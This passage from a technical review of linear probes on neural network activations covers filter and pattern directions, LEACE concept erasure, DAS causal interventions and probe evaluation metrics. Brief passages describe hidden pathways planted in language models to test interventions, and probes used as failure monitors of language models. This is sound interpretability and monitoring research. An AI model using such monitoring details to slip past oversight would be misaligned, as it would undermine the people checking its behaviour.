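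Fel and colleagues tested these directions on bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training data every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, so a classifier could tell them apart from the background alone. They estimated a background direction in the vision model DINOv2 from separate images, penalised the classifier's sensitivity to changes along that direction, and measured its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

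With the regression direction, this accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one, compared with above 94% for both with the difference of means. Values of γ between 1 and 2 worked about equally well, and accuracy fell at higher values. Changing the background moves the activations along the pattern, so a classifier can be insensitive to the filter direction and still be affected by the background.

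Fel and colleagues also used difference-of-means directions in language models, but did not test the whole family there. In an experiment on harmful replies, a difference of means worked better than probes as a training signal. However, they took the difference of means from a frozen copy of the model and kept updating the probes during training, so the two signals differed in more than their directions.

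They apply the same distinction to sparse autoencoders, where the encoder's weights for a feature are a filter and the decoder's direction is a pattern. They recommend the encoder for detecting a concept and the decoder for specifying a direction that a model should not rely on.

### Removing a target from the activations

Researchers sometimes want to delete a quantity from a network's activations, to protect private information or to see how the network behaves without it. Removing the component along the probe's weights leaves part of that quantity in the activations.

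In the essay example, the component along (1, −1) is $(s/2, -s/2)$. Subtracting it leaves

$$h_1' = \frac{s}{2} + d, \qquad h_2' = \frac{s}{2} + d$$

A newly fitted probe can still predict quality with an R² of 0.2, even though the original probe now gives zero for every essay. Neuron 2, which had carried no information about quality, now carries some.

Removing the component along the pattern (1, 0) sets neuron 1 to zero and leaves only *d* in neuron 2, so no linear probe can do better than predicting the mean.

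A linear edit $P$ changes the activations' covariance with the target from $c$ to $Pc$. With squared error, a linear probe is useless exactly when this covariance is zero, so the edit must remove the direction $c$, which is the pattern of the OLS probe. Removing the filter direction does this only if the filter is parallel to the pattern.

*LEACE* (2023) proves a corresponding result for classes. No linear classifier can beat a constant prediction, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. One direction follows from Jensen's inequality. The average of a linear function over a class is its value at the class's average activation, so the average convex loss over the class is at least the loss at that value. If all the classes have the same average activation, this value is the same for every class, and always predicting it does at least as well as the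 classifier.

Many edits satisfy this condition, and the paper derives the one that changes the activations least, called least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). For a single target and centred activations, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - a\,\hat{y}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the OLS prediction and $a$ its pattern. LEACE thus uses the filter to measure how much of the target is present and subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the essay example the result is $(d, d)$. Neuron 1 loses the signal but keeps its information about length, which setting it to zero would have destroyed. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting neuron 1 to zero.

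If the activations have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations, the filter and the pattern are the same. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that in this case, deleting a concept by steering, a common way to edit activations, is equivalent to LEACE.

LEACE removes only what a linear probe can read. Fel and colleagues applied it at layer 9 of DINOv2 while training the whole model on the bird task. A refitted linear probe could barely detect the background at that layer (AUC 0.59), but a nonlinear probe still had an AUC above 0.98. Activations for the two backgrounds had the same average but varied around it in different directions. Within two layers, the network had converted this difference into one that a linear probe could detect.

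The target can also remain linearly readable within groups after erasure. Suppose a language model answers short questions correctly more often than long ones. Let *q* be 1 for short questions and −1 for long ones, let *y* be 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and let their correlation be 0.5. Neuron A's activation is *q* and neuron B's is *y*. To erase *y*, LEACE sets neuron B to zero and changes neuron A to $q - y/2$. Neuron A is now uncorrelated with *y* over all the questions. But among short questions its activation is 0.5 for every right answer and 1.5 for every wrong one, so anyone who knows the question's length can tell from neuron A whether the answer was right.

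He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable when two yes-or-no labels are associated. No edit can hide one label from linear probes both overall and within the groups defined by the other label, unless it also removes the linear signal for that other label. They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, and some information about the erased label remained within groups in all four vision models. The results within groups differed more from those on the whole dataset when the attributes were more strongly associated.

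### Accuracy, weights and patterns as evidence

Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest avoiding the problem with weights by interpreting only a probe's accuracy. Accuracy on held-out data shows that the target is linearly decodable from the layer as a whole, and fitting separate probes to parts of the layer can narrow down the location. In the essay example, neuron 1 alone has an R² of 0.5 and neuron 2 alone has 0. Adding neuron 2 to a probe that already uses neuron 1 raises R² by 0.5, even though neuron 2 carries no signal, so each part needs to be tested by itself.

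If a probe predicts well, we can conclude only that at least one of the neurons with a nonzero weight carries information about the target, and the weights don't show which. As with Lasso, a zero weight may just mean that the neuron is redundant.

A nonzero entry in the OLS pattern means that the neuron's activation is correlated with the target, possibly only because both are correlated with something else. For the right and wrong answers above, the pattern is (0.5, 1), so neuron A's entry is half of neuron B's, even though neuron A responds only to question length. The regression weights are (0, 1), which correctly give neuron A no weight, but only because neuron B is a perfect copy of the target. Adding noise with variance 1 to neuron B would change the weights to (0.29, 0.43), so neither weights nor patterns can reliably separate a target from its correlates.

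Patterns computed from weights are also unreliable when the probe predicts poorly. As the table of penalised probes shows, any distractor left in the prediction also appears in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise using held-out accuracy to decide whether a pattern is worth interpreting. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, repeat the warning and give an example where patterns helped. They recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 20 people looking at pictures of living and non-living things. The patterns showed the information near the back of the head after 100 milliseconds and towards the sides after 300, which fits what is known about vision, while the raw weights showed this much less clearly.

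Computing the covariance with the target avoids the errors of a poor probe, but it introduces sampling errors, which are largest along the directions where activations vary most. In Llama-2-7B, as described earlier, the top principal component had a variance of 25,570, and a ridge probe for birth years pointed in a direction with a variance of 3.83. With 6,400 examples and a target of variance 1, chance alone gives the top component a covariance of about $\sqrt{25{,}570/6{,}400} \approx 2$ with the target. A direction with variance 3.83 can't have a covariance above $\sqrt{3.83} \approx 1.96$, even if it predicts the target perfectly. On raw activations, a difference of means may therefore mostly reflect noise in high-variance directions. OLS is instead vulnerable to noise in low-variance directions.

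Correlations, unlike covariances, put all directions on the same scale. But a strong distractor lowers a neuron's correlation with the target without changing its covariance. In the essay example, neuron 1's correlation with quality is only 0.71. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, a map of correlations matched the true pattern less well (0.87) than a map of covariances did (at least 0.96).

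## Whether the network uses the direction a probe finds

A probe can predict a target perfectly from activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose two neurons each have an activation equal to an essay's quality, and the later layers use only the first. A probe on the second neuron has an R² of 1, but changing that neuron has no effect on the output. To find out whether a network uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activation along it and see whether the output changes.

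### Swapping one component

The usual test takes two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on both, replaces the base activation's component along the probe direction with the source's, and lets the network finish. If $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\right) v$$

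Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays the same. If the network uses $v$ to represent the target, the output should now fit the source's value of the target.

Suppose the later layers respond to the activation through a weighted sum $r \cdot h$. The swap changes this sum by

$$\left(v \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\right)\,(r \cdot v)$$

The first factor is how far apart the two inputs' activations are along $v$, and the second is how strongly the network responds to a change along $v$. If either is zero, the swap has no effect.

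*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of why the direction matters. A network has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it answers yes if the neurons' activations sum to more than 1.8. The activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for A = 0 and B = 1, and (0.60, 1.28) for A = B = 1. Copying only the first neuron's activation from the second case into the first gives a sum of 1.54, so the network still answers no. Copying the component along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead gives (0.60, 1.28), and the answer becomes yes. The network represents A separately from B, but along a direction that mixes both neurons.

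Geiger and colleagues find such directions with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts from a random direction, performs many swaps, measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent while the network's weights stay frozen. It is a useful comparison for probes because it trains the direction only on the results of interventions, while probes train it only on how well it predicts the target.

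### A toy transformer with known beliefs

Emneby and colleagues compared OLS, ridge and DAS directions for the same targets in two networks. The first network is a four-layer transformer that predicts the next symbol from a process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends only on the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. They know the process, so they can calculate the exact belief state for any sequence and the correct output for any belief state. They fitted the probes to every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted by probability, so there is no sampling error.

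They steered this network by making the smallest change to the activation that shifts the probe's reading to a chosen belief. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the resulting output and the correct output. The table gives the results for both networks. Probe error is the mean squared error on the data used for fitting. For DAS, it comes from a linear readout fitted afterwards.

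| Network | Direction | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
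| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On the toy transformer, the OLS probe reads the belief far more accurately than the ridge probe, but steering with it has almost no effect, and its intervention loss is about 110 times higher than the ridge probe's. Testing on held-out data wouldn't catch this problem, because the OLS probe is more accurate there too. Its error on sequences Emneby and colleagues held out was 0.00043, against 0.0049 for ridge.

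The OLS weights explain much of this. They are largest along directions in which the activations barely vary, as the per-component formula given earlier predicts. One principal component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ has 91.5% of the squared weight, though it must account for less than a billionth of the variance in the predictions. With weights this large, a tiny change to the activation is enough to shift the probe's reading, and the network hardly responds to that change.

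Components that have no effect alone could still matter in combination. To check this, the researchers restricted DAS to the seven components with the largest OLS weights, which hold over 99.9% of the squared weight, and found no direction that changed the output much.

### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

The second test uses the birth-year probes of Llama-2-7B again, this time fitted to all 8,000 people. Each prompt named a person and ended with "was born in 19", so that the next digit would be the decade. Emneby and colleagues took the layer 8 activations at the last token of the name and swapped components of them between people. They then measured the model's expected decade, which is the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities. If a component from someone born in the 1980s replaces that of someone born in the 1920s, a successful swap should move the expected decade from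 about 2 to about 8.

With no intervention, the mean squared difference from the source's decade is 13.7, a typical error of 3.7 decades. Swapping along the OLS direction leaves it at 13.7. Swapping along the ridge direction reduces it to 7.1 (a typical error of 2.7 decades) and DAS reduces it to 6.4 (2.5 decades), so ridge achieves about 91% of DAS's improvement. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) had already changed the birth years that models output by intervening along single directions. The OLS probe therefore failed to find a usable direction even though one exists.

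About half the loss remains even with DAS. Some of it probably comes from birth years the model doesn't know, since the targets were the true years. Swapping the whole activation would have shown how much improvement was possible at this layer.

Swaps along the OLS direction are also small, because activations vary little along it. The standard deviation is 0.14 along the OLS direction and 2.0 along the ridge direction, so an OLS swap typically moves the activation about a fourteenth as far. The result shows that the network makes little use of the natural variation along the OLS direction, but a much larger change along it might still affect the output.

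DAS again found nothing effective when confined to the 100 components with the largest OLS weights. These components account for only 34.8% of the squared weight, so the check is less complete than on the toy transformer.

### Choosing λ for prediction or for intervention

A ridge probe's error on its training data can only rise as λ grows, but the intervention loss fell and then rose in both networks. On Llama, the ridge direction was also closest to DAS at the λ with the lowest intervention loss.

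The λ that predicts best can therefore differ from the one whose direction the network uses. The toy transformer shows this clearly, because OLS predicted held-out data best but failed at steering. The evidence from Llama is less clear, because OLS also had a higher held-out error than ridge there, so ordinary cross-validation would have rejected it. Emneby and colleagues report held-out error for only these two probes, so it is unknown whether cross-validation would have picked a λ near 10,000.

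The distinction between filter and pattern may explain why an intermediate λ works best, though this is an inference. A swap uses the same direction to read the difference between two inputs and to write it into the base. The OLS filter suits reading and its pattern suits writing. On raw activations, a larger λ turns the ridge direction from the filter towards the pattern, so an intermediate λ is a compromise between the two. If this is right, an intervention that reads with the OLS filter and writes along its pattern, as LEACE does, might steer well without any regularisation. Emneby and colleagues did not test such an intervention.

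Emneby and colleagues tested only one language model and one attribute, and they used continuous targets, whereas most probes in practice are logistic. They also needed intervention data to choose λ, so researchers who can't intervene can't use their method. They measured the ridge probe's intervention loss on the same data they used to choose λ, which may make the probe look slightly better than it is, but the effect should be small because they chose from only about a dozen values.

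Ridge regularisation is not guaranteed to find a direction the network uses, because it would suppress a low-variance component even if the network relied on it.

### The case for unpenalised directions

*Molecules Meet Language* uses a model that compresses each molecule into a latent vector of 256 numbers and rebuilds the molecule from it. The paper steers with OLS directions and uses ridge only to check prediction, because the ridge penalty can shrink or rotate the weight vector. It also points out that, for a step of a given length, moving along a probe's weights raises that probe's prediction the most. This is equally true of ridge probes, so it isn't a reason to prefer OLS.

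The researchers moved 50 molecules up to 150 units in each direction along the OLS weights, decoded the results and recalculated their properties with chemistry software. The steering worked, with the median rising fairly steadily for six properties, including lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat) and polar surface area. Good prediction did not guarantee steady changes, though. In a simpler model, OLS probes predicted the number of hydrogen-bond acceptors with an R² of 0.71, but the decoded property often stayed flat near the starting molecule and then changed abruptly.

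The study compares how well OLS and ridge predict 14 properties. The "adjusted" columns use what is left of each property after removing the part predictable from simple features of the molecule's text encoding, such as its length.

| Property | OLS R² | Ridge R² | OLS R², adjusted | Ridge R², adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of non-hydrogen atoms | 0.975 | 0.988 | 0.655 | 0.769 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.797 | 0.844 | 0.686 | 0.755 |
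| Polar surface area | 0.806 | 0.867 | 0.686 | 0.773 |
| Share of saturated carbon atoms | 0.895 | 0.915 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Atoms joining two rings at a single point | 0.088 | 0.107 | 0.073 | 0.091 |
| Mean of all 14 | 0.707 | 0.741 | 0.564 | 0.625 |

A second table repeats the ridge probes on all three of the study's models and finds the same model best for every property.

Ridge's advantage looks too large to come from the penalty. With 635,522 training molecules and only 256 weights, overfitting should raise the OLS probe's held-out error by about 0.04%, which leaves ridge almost no overfitting to correct. The two sets of probes probably differed in some other way, such as the data or the preprocessing. More fundamentally, the study never tests steering with a ridge direction, so it shows that OLS directions can work but not that they work better than ridge directions.

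The two studies may be compatible if their activation spaces have different variance structures. This is an inference, because *Molecules Meet Language* does not report the variances. Training pushed the molecular model's latent vectors towards a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. If the variances were about equal, ridge would shrink every component by about the same proportion and find nearly the same direction as OLS. In Llama's residual stream, by contrast, the components' variances range from tiny to enormous. The molecular decoder also has to rebuild the whole molecule from the latent vector, so it may leave fewer directions unused. However, the push towards equal variances was weak, and models of this type sometimes leave part of the latent vector almost unused.

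The molecular study also has more data, about 2,500 examples per dimension against 2 for Llama, so sampling noise should matter much less. Refitting on 100 resampled datasets gave nearly the same OLS directions for almost all properties. But this stability doesn't show that the network uses those directions, since the toy transformer's OLS direction failed even with no sampling noise.

The length of the steps may matter as much as the variances. If the latent vectors followed the intended distribution, their standard deviation along any direction would be about 1, and a step of 150 would go far outside the natural range. Long steps can make even a poorly aligned direction effective. In Llama, the OLS direction is 84.7° from the DAS direction, so each unit along OLS moves the activation 0.09 units along DAS. A push of about 44 units along OLS would therefore move the activation as far along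 DAS as a typical DAS swap does. A fairer test would compare OLS and ridge directions on the molecular model using swaps of natural size.

### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its three neurons have activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first neuron does not affect the output, and the second is always zero.

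Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the direction represented the input. A swap changes the output only if the two inputs differ along the direction and moving along it affects the output. Here the difference comes from the first neuron, which has no effect on the output, and the effect comes from the second, which is the same for every input.

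Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something. Changing the activations of one layer's feed-forward neurons along a DAS direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, even though replacing all of those neurons' activations didn't reduce the preference. The effect fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the next step. The same test on a direction in the residual stream only reduced the effect from 141% to 128%. They argue that the residual stream, where Emneby and colleagues placed their probes, is less prone to this problem.

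In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to calling such results illusions. They regard the results as facts about how networks represent information, and note that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They also apply the test to the three-neuron network and find that it rejects the third neuron, which is the one that passes on the input. Removing the ignored part of the direction makes the swap give 1.8 instead of 5, but only if the shortened direction is left at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' method, the swap gives 5 again, but it also gives 5 with the misleading direction. The test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, so the example doesn't settle the dispute.

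Emneby and colleagues reply that their interventions target only valid beliefs and, on Llama, copy values that the source actually has. This reduces the risk, but a natural value can still create an unnatural combination. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this geometry to show that such departures are hard to avoid, and measures them for several methods, including DAS. The departures are harmless to many conclusions if they don't affect later layers, but they can mislead if they activate a pathway that natural inputs never activate.

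To measure how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the normal prompts. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of successful DAS swaps depended on the planted pathways when the pathways drove neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range, the share was 6% to 25%. The misleading swaps on this task tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine swaps were, so closeness was not evidence that a swap was genuine.

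In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The same check detected 80% to 94% of the planted cases that pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that didn't, so it could have missed pathways that keep neurons within their normal range.

Hidden pathways produce false successes, so they can't explain why the OLS directions failed. They are a greater concern for DAS, which searches for any direction that changes the output. They are much less of a concern for ridge probes, because interventions only help to choose among about a dozen directions fitted for prediction. The 26.3° angle between the ridge and DAS directions on Llama is therefore some evidence that DAS found a direction the model uses. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would almost always be within 3° of perpendicular, but that comparison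 makes the agreement look stronger than it is, because both methods tend to avoid directions with little variance.

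## Measures of how well a probe predicts

R² is one of several scores for a probe, and it can disagree with others, such as correlation. Suppose five essays have marks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a probe predicts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The predictions rise in a straight line with the marks, so the correlation is 1. But the squared errors add up to 55, compared with 10 for predicting the mean mark every time, so R² is 1 − 55/10 = −4.5. This probe can reliably pick out the best of these essays, even though its predicted marks are less accurate overall than guessing the mean.

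### Continuous targets

Mean squared error (MSE) suits a reader who needs the value itself, such as an engine score, because its square root is a typical error in the target's units. R² measures the error relative to the target's variance, so it can be compared between targets on different scales, but it also depends on how varied the test items are. A typical error of half a mark gives an R² of about 0.88 if the marks have a variance of 2, and 0 if they have a variance of 0.25.

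Pearson correlation, the covariance divided by both standard deviations, measures how closely predictions and targets follow a straight line. It does not depend on the line's offset or steepness. Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks, so it depends only on order. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of items that the probe puts in the right order, also depends only on order, and guessing gives 50%. For normally distributed predictions and targets with Pearson correlation $r$, pairwise accuracy equals $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, so at a correlation of 0.5 the probe orders two thirds of pairs correctly.

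| Predictions for marks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | MSE | R² | Pearson | Spearman | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 11 | −4.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 1.62 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 5.0 | 2.27 | −0.13 | 0.75 | 1 | 100% |
| 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% |

The last probe has the highest R² but ranks items least accurately. Spearman correlation or pairwise accuracy is a better measure than R² when a probe will be used to choose the best of several answers or sort questions by difficulty.

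The exact relation between R² and the Pearson correlation $r$ is

$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(\frac{s_{\hat y}}{s_y} - r\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar{\hat y} - \bar y}{s_y}\right)^2$$

where $s_{\hat y}$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the predictions and targets, and the bars mark their means. The second term penalises predictions with the wrong spread, and the third penalises a wrong average. In the first row of the table, the three terms are 1, 1 and 4.5.

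Ridge and Lasso can lower R² just by shrinking the spread of a probe's predictions. If a penalty multiplies an OLS probe's predictions, measured from their mean, by a factor $k$, then R² drops from $r^2$ to $r^2(2k - k^2)$, while the correlation and the ranking stay the same. In the earlier example with two components, the strongest ridge penalty cut R² from 0.64 to 0.048, but the predictions still had a correlation of 0.8 with the target. Rescaling the predictions with a slope and an offset fitted on validation data would restore nearly all of the lost R². When several components matter, the penalty usually shrinks them by different factors, which can also change the ranking.

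Different measures can also favour different methods in practice. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked language models to rate responses and fitted probes to the activations at the point where the rating would appear. With Phi-4, the probe ordered 80% of pairs correctly on average over ten benchmarks, against 74% for the ratings the model wrote on a 10-point scale. On seven benchmarks with marks from 1 to 5, the probe's average Pearson correlation was 0.46, against 0.59 for the written ratings. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the probe's training loss, which is meant for yes-or-no targets, pushed its outputs towards the extremes. Spearman correlations on the same marks would have tested this, because they depend only on the order of the outputs, which such a push doesn't change.

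Pairwise accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled. The written ratings were often equal, and the study broke ties at random. Under that rule, a judge that ranks 40% of pairs correctly, ranks 10% incorrectly and ties on the other 50% has an expected accuracy of 65%, because half of the ties are broken correctly by chance.

### Yes-or-no targets

Accuracy is the share of items that a probe puts on the correct side of a threshold. It can be misleadingly high when one answer is common. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting got 92% of the mathematics questions right by majority vote, so a probe that always predicted success would be 92% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on yes items and on no items, would be 50%. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports balanced accuracy for this reason, although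 its classes are only mildly unequal (42 to 58).

The AUC used in earlier sections is pairwise accuracy restricted to pairs with one yes and one no. It needs no threshold and does not change with the share of yes items, which makes it a good measure of ranking. An alarm has to use one threshold, though, and AUC averages over all of them. Consider two probes for failures:

- Probe X ranks half of the failures above every success and scatters the other half at random among the successes.
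- Probe Y ranks every failure above the lower half of the successes, but scatters the failures at random among the upper half.

Probes X and Y both have an AUC of 0.75, but if false alarms are allowed on 10% of successes, X misses 45% of failures and Y misses 80%. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which tests probes as monitors of language models, therefore reports both the AUC and the miss rate at a 10% false-alarm rate.

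Even that measure doesn't account for how rare failures are. If 100 of 10,000 answers are failures, and X catches 55 of them but raises 990 false alarms, only about one alarm in twenty is real. Anyone who has to check the alarms needs to know this fraction, called precision, at the failure rate they expect in use.

Researchers sometimes turn a continuous target into a yes-or-no one by splitting it at a threshold, and the choice of threshold affects the score. *Confidence Without Cause* tried five thresholds and got AUCs between 0.722 and 0.746, with 0.731 at the one it had fixed in advance.

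### Ordered ratings

Essay marks are ordered categories, and assessment researchers usually measure agreement on them with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } (\hat y_i - y_i)^2}{\text{mean of } (\hat y_i - y_j)^2 \text{ over all } i, j}$$

Quadratic weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between predictions and true marks to the mean squared difference expected if they were paired at random. Because differences are squared, a disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If a probe predicts 2, 3, 4 and 5 for true marks of 1, 2, 3 and 4, its Pearson correlation is 1, its kappa is 0.71 and its R² is 0.2.

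Kappa needs predictions on the rating scale, so researchers round the probe's outputs. Rounding can erase the differences between shrunken predictions. The predictions from 2.8 to 3.2 in the table above all round to 3, which gives a kappa of 0 despite a perfect ranking. Kappa also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and doesn't distinguish a constant bias from random scatter.

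Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but it pools everyone's ratings to calculate expected disagreement. It handles any number of raters and missing ratings. Its ordinal version measures the distance between two marks by how many ratings fall between them, so it doesn't assume that marks are equally spaced. Alpha is most useful for measuring how well human raters agree, which limits how well any probe can predict their ratings (the next section discusses such ceilings). Adding the probe as a fifth rater beside four people is a poor test of the probe, since six of the ten pairs of raters don't involve it. Kappa and alpha, like R², fall when the test items are less varied, even if the errors stay the same size.

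### Calibration

If a probe outputs 0.7 for a hundred questions and the model answers about 70 of them correctly, those outputs are calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the actual success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of items. A probe that gives every question the overall success rate has an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5, so a low ECE alone does not show that a probe separates the questions the model answers correctly from those it doesn't. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that rescaling a probe's outputs without changing their order never changes the AUC, even if it badly distorts the probabilities.

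The Brier score combines the two. It is the mean squared error between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Dividing it by the outcome's variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives R². If half of all attempts succeed, the variance is 0.25, so a Brier score of 0.19 corresponds to an R² of 0.24.

In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) show how much the quality of a probe's ranking can differ from the quality of its calibration. They translated 3,000 mathematics problems into nine languages and fitted ridge probes to predict whether a language model would solve each version. The table gives the averages over the nine languages for Qwen3-4B, with the same number of training prompts in each row.

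| Training prompts | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.213 |
| All ten languages | 0.741 | 0.043 | 0.190 |
| The test language | 0.758 | 0.031 | 0.183 |

The English probe ranks problems in other languages almost as well as a probe trained on each language, but its calibration error is four times as large. Calibration error matters when comparing scores from different probes. Paganelli and colleagues used one probe per model to send each problem to the model with the highest predicted success. Recalibrating the English probes raised the share of successful answers from 80.8% to 85.0% without changing how each probe ranked the problems.

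Platt scaling recalibrates a probe's scores by passing them through an S-shaped curve with two fitted parameters. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises. Both methods need data set aside for fitting. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) splits its held-out questions in two, fits the calibration on one half and measures expected calibration error (ECE) on the other.

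Calibrated R² extends the idea to continuous targets. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) needed it in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* because they read activations along fixed random directions, whose outputs have no meaningful scale. Their target was the network's eventual error on each input. They sorted the outputs on a calibration set into 20 equally filled bins, replaced each test output with the average target of its bin, and calculated R² on the test set. In a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces in photographs, the random directions had an average calibrated R² of 0.064 and an average squared Pearson correlation of 0.026, so the relationship was mostly nonlinear. For ridge probes on the same activations, the two figures were 0.190 and 0.187.

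Calibrated R² removes the penalty for shrinkage, but also for faults other than a wrong scale. The bins can follow a U-shaped curve, with large errors at both the highest and lowest outputs. Such a probe could have a high calibrated R² and a Spearman correlation near 0. Calibrated R² is therefore a poor measure of ranking, and it should be reported with ordinary R² if the claim is that the value can be read directly with a linear probe.

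### Choosing layers and penalties on the test set

Any of these measures can mislead if the test data influenced the probe. The most common case is reporting the best of many layers. If 20 layers are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the highest score is on average about 1.9 standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 0.03, that adds 0.056 to the reported AUC. Neighbouring layers' errors are correlated, so the real bias is usually smaller. In the earlier example from *Character Information in Language Models*, it was at most 0.019.

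The bias from choosing a layer on test data can also be much larger. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed networks for electrical brain recordings in 36 combinations of model, benchmark and training status. Choosing on test data instead of validation data raised the reported peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of the 36 combinations, a middle layer appeared to beat the output layer only because of this choice. In 11, a middle layer still beat the output layer when the choice was made on validation data. One of the benchmarks had recordings from only four test subjects, so chance could strongly affect its scores.

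The validation score of the chosen layer is inflated too, for the same reason. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared validation and test scores in 12 language models and found that the test score was lower in nine of them, with an average gap of 4.3% and a maximum of 14.1%.

Tuning λ on the test set causes the same bias. Nested cross-validation avoids it by choosing λ with a second round of cross-validation inside each training fold. *From Behavior to Mechanism* does this for probes with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples. The bias is often small when there are few settings to compare. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared nested cross-validation with a fixed setting in two models. The AUCs differed by 0.005 and 0.026, in opposite directions and within the variation between folds. The bias can also develop more slowly, as researchers look at test results,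 revise the analysis and test again on the same data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) calls this test-set erosion and recommends fresh test data once it has happened.

### Near-duplicates across the split

Near-copies shared between the training and test sets usually inflate the score, sometimes greatly. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an AUC close to 1 in a control experiment designed to contain no signal. Averaging activations over short, formulaic responses had produced identical vectors, and ordinary cross-validation had put copies in both training and test folds. Keeping all copies of a vector in the same fold removed the leak.

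If the copies have opposite labels, the score falls instead. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset that includes each question twice, once with a text that contradicts the model's knowledge and once without. When a random split put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe matched the test item to its training copy and predicted that copy's label, which was wrong. Accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, far below chance, and rose to 56% when both versions were kept in the same set.

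### Representations of different width

A wider activation vector gives a probe more inputs to combine, so a probe may predict better on a larger model partly because the model's activation vectors are wider. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a linear probe can succeed simply because the activations are a rich nonlinear expansion of the input, which a random network also provides.

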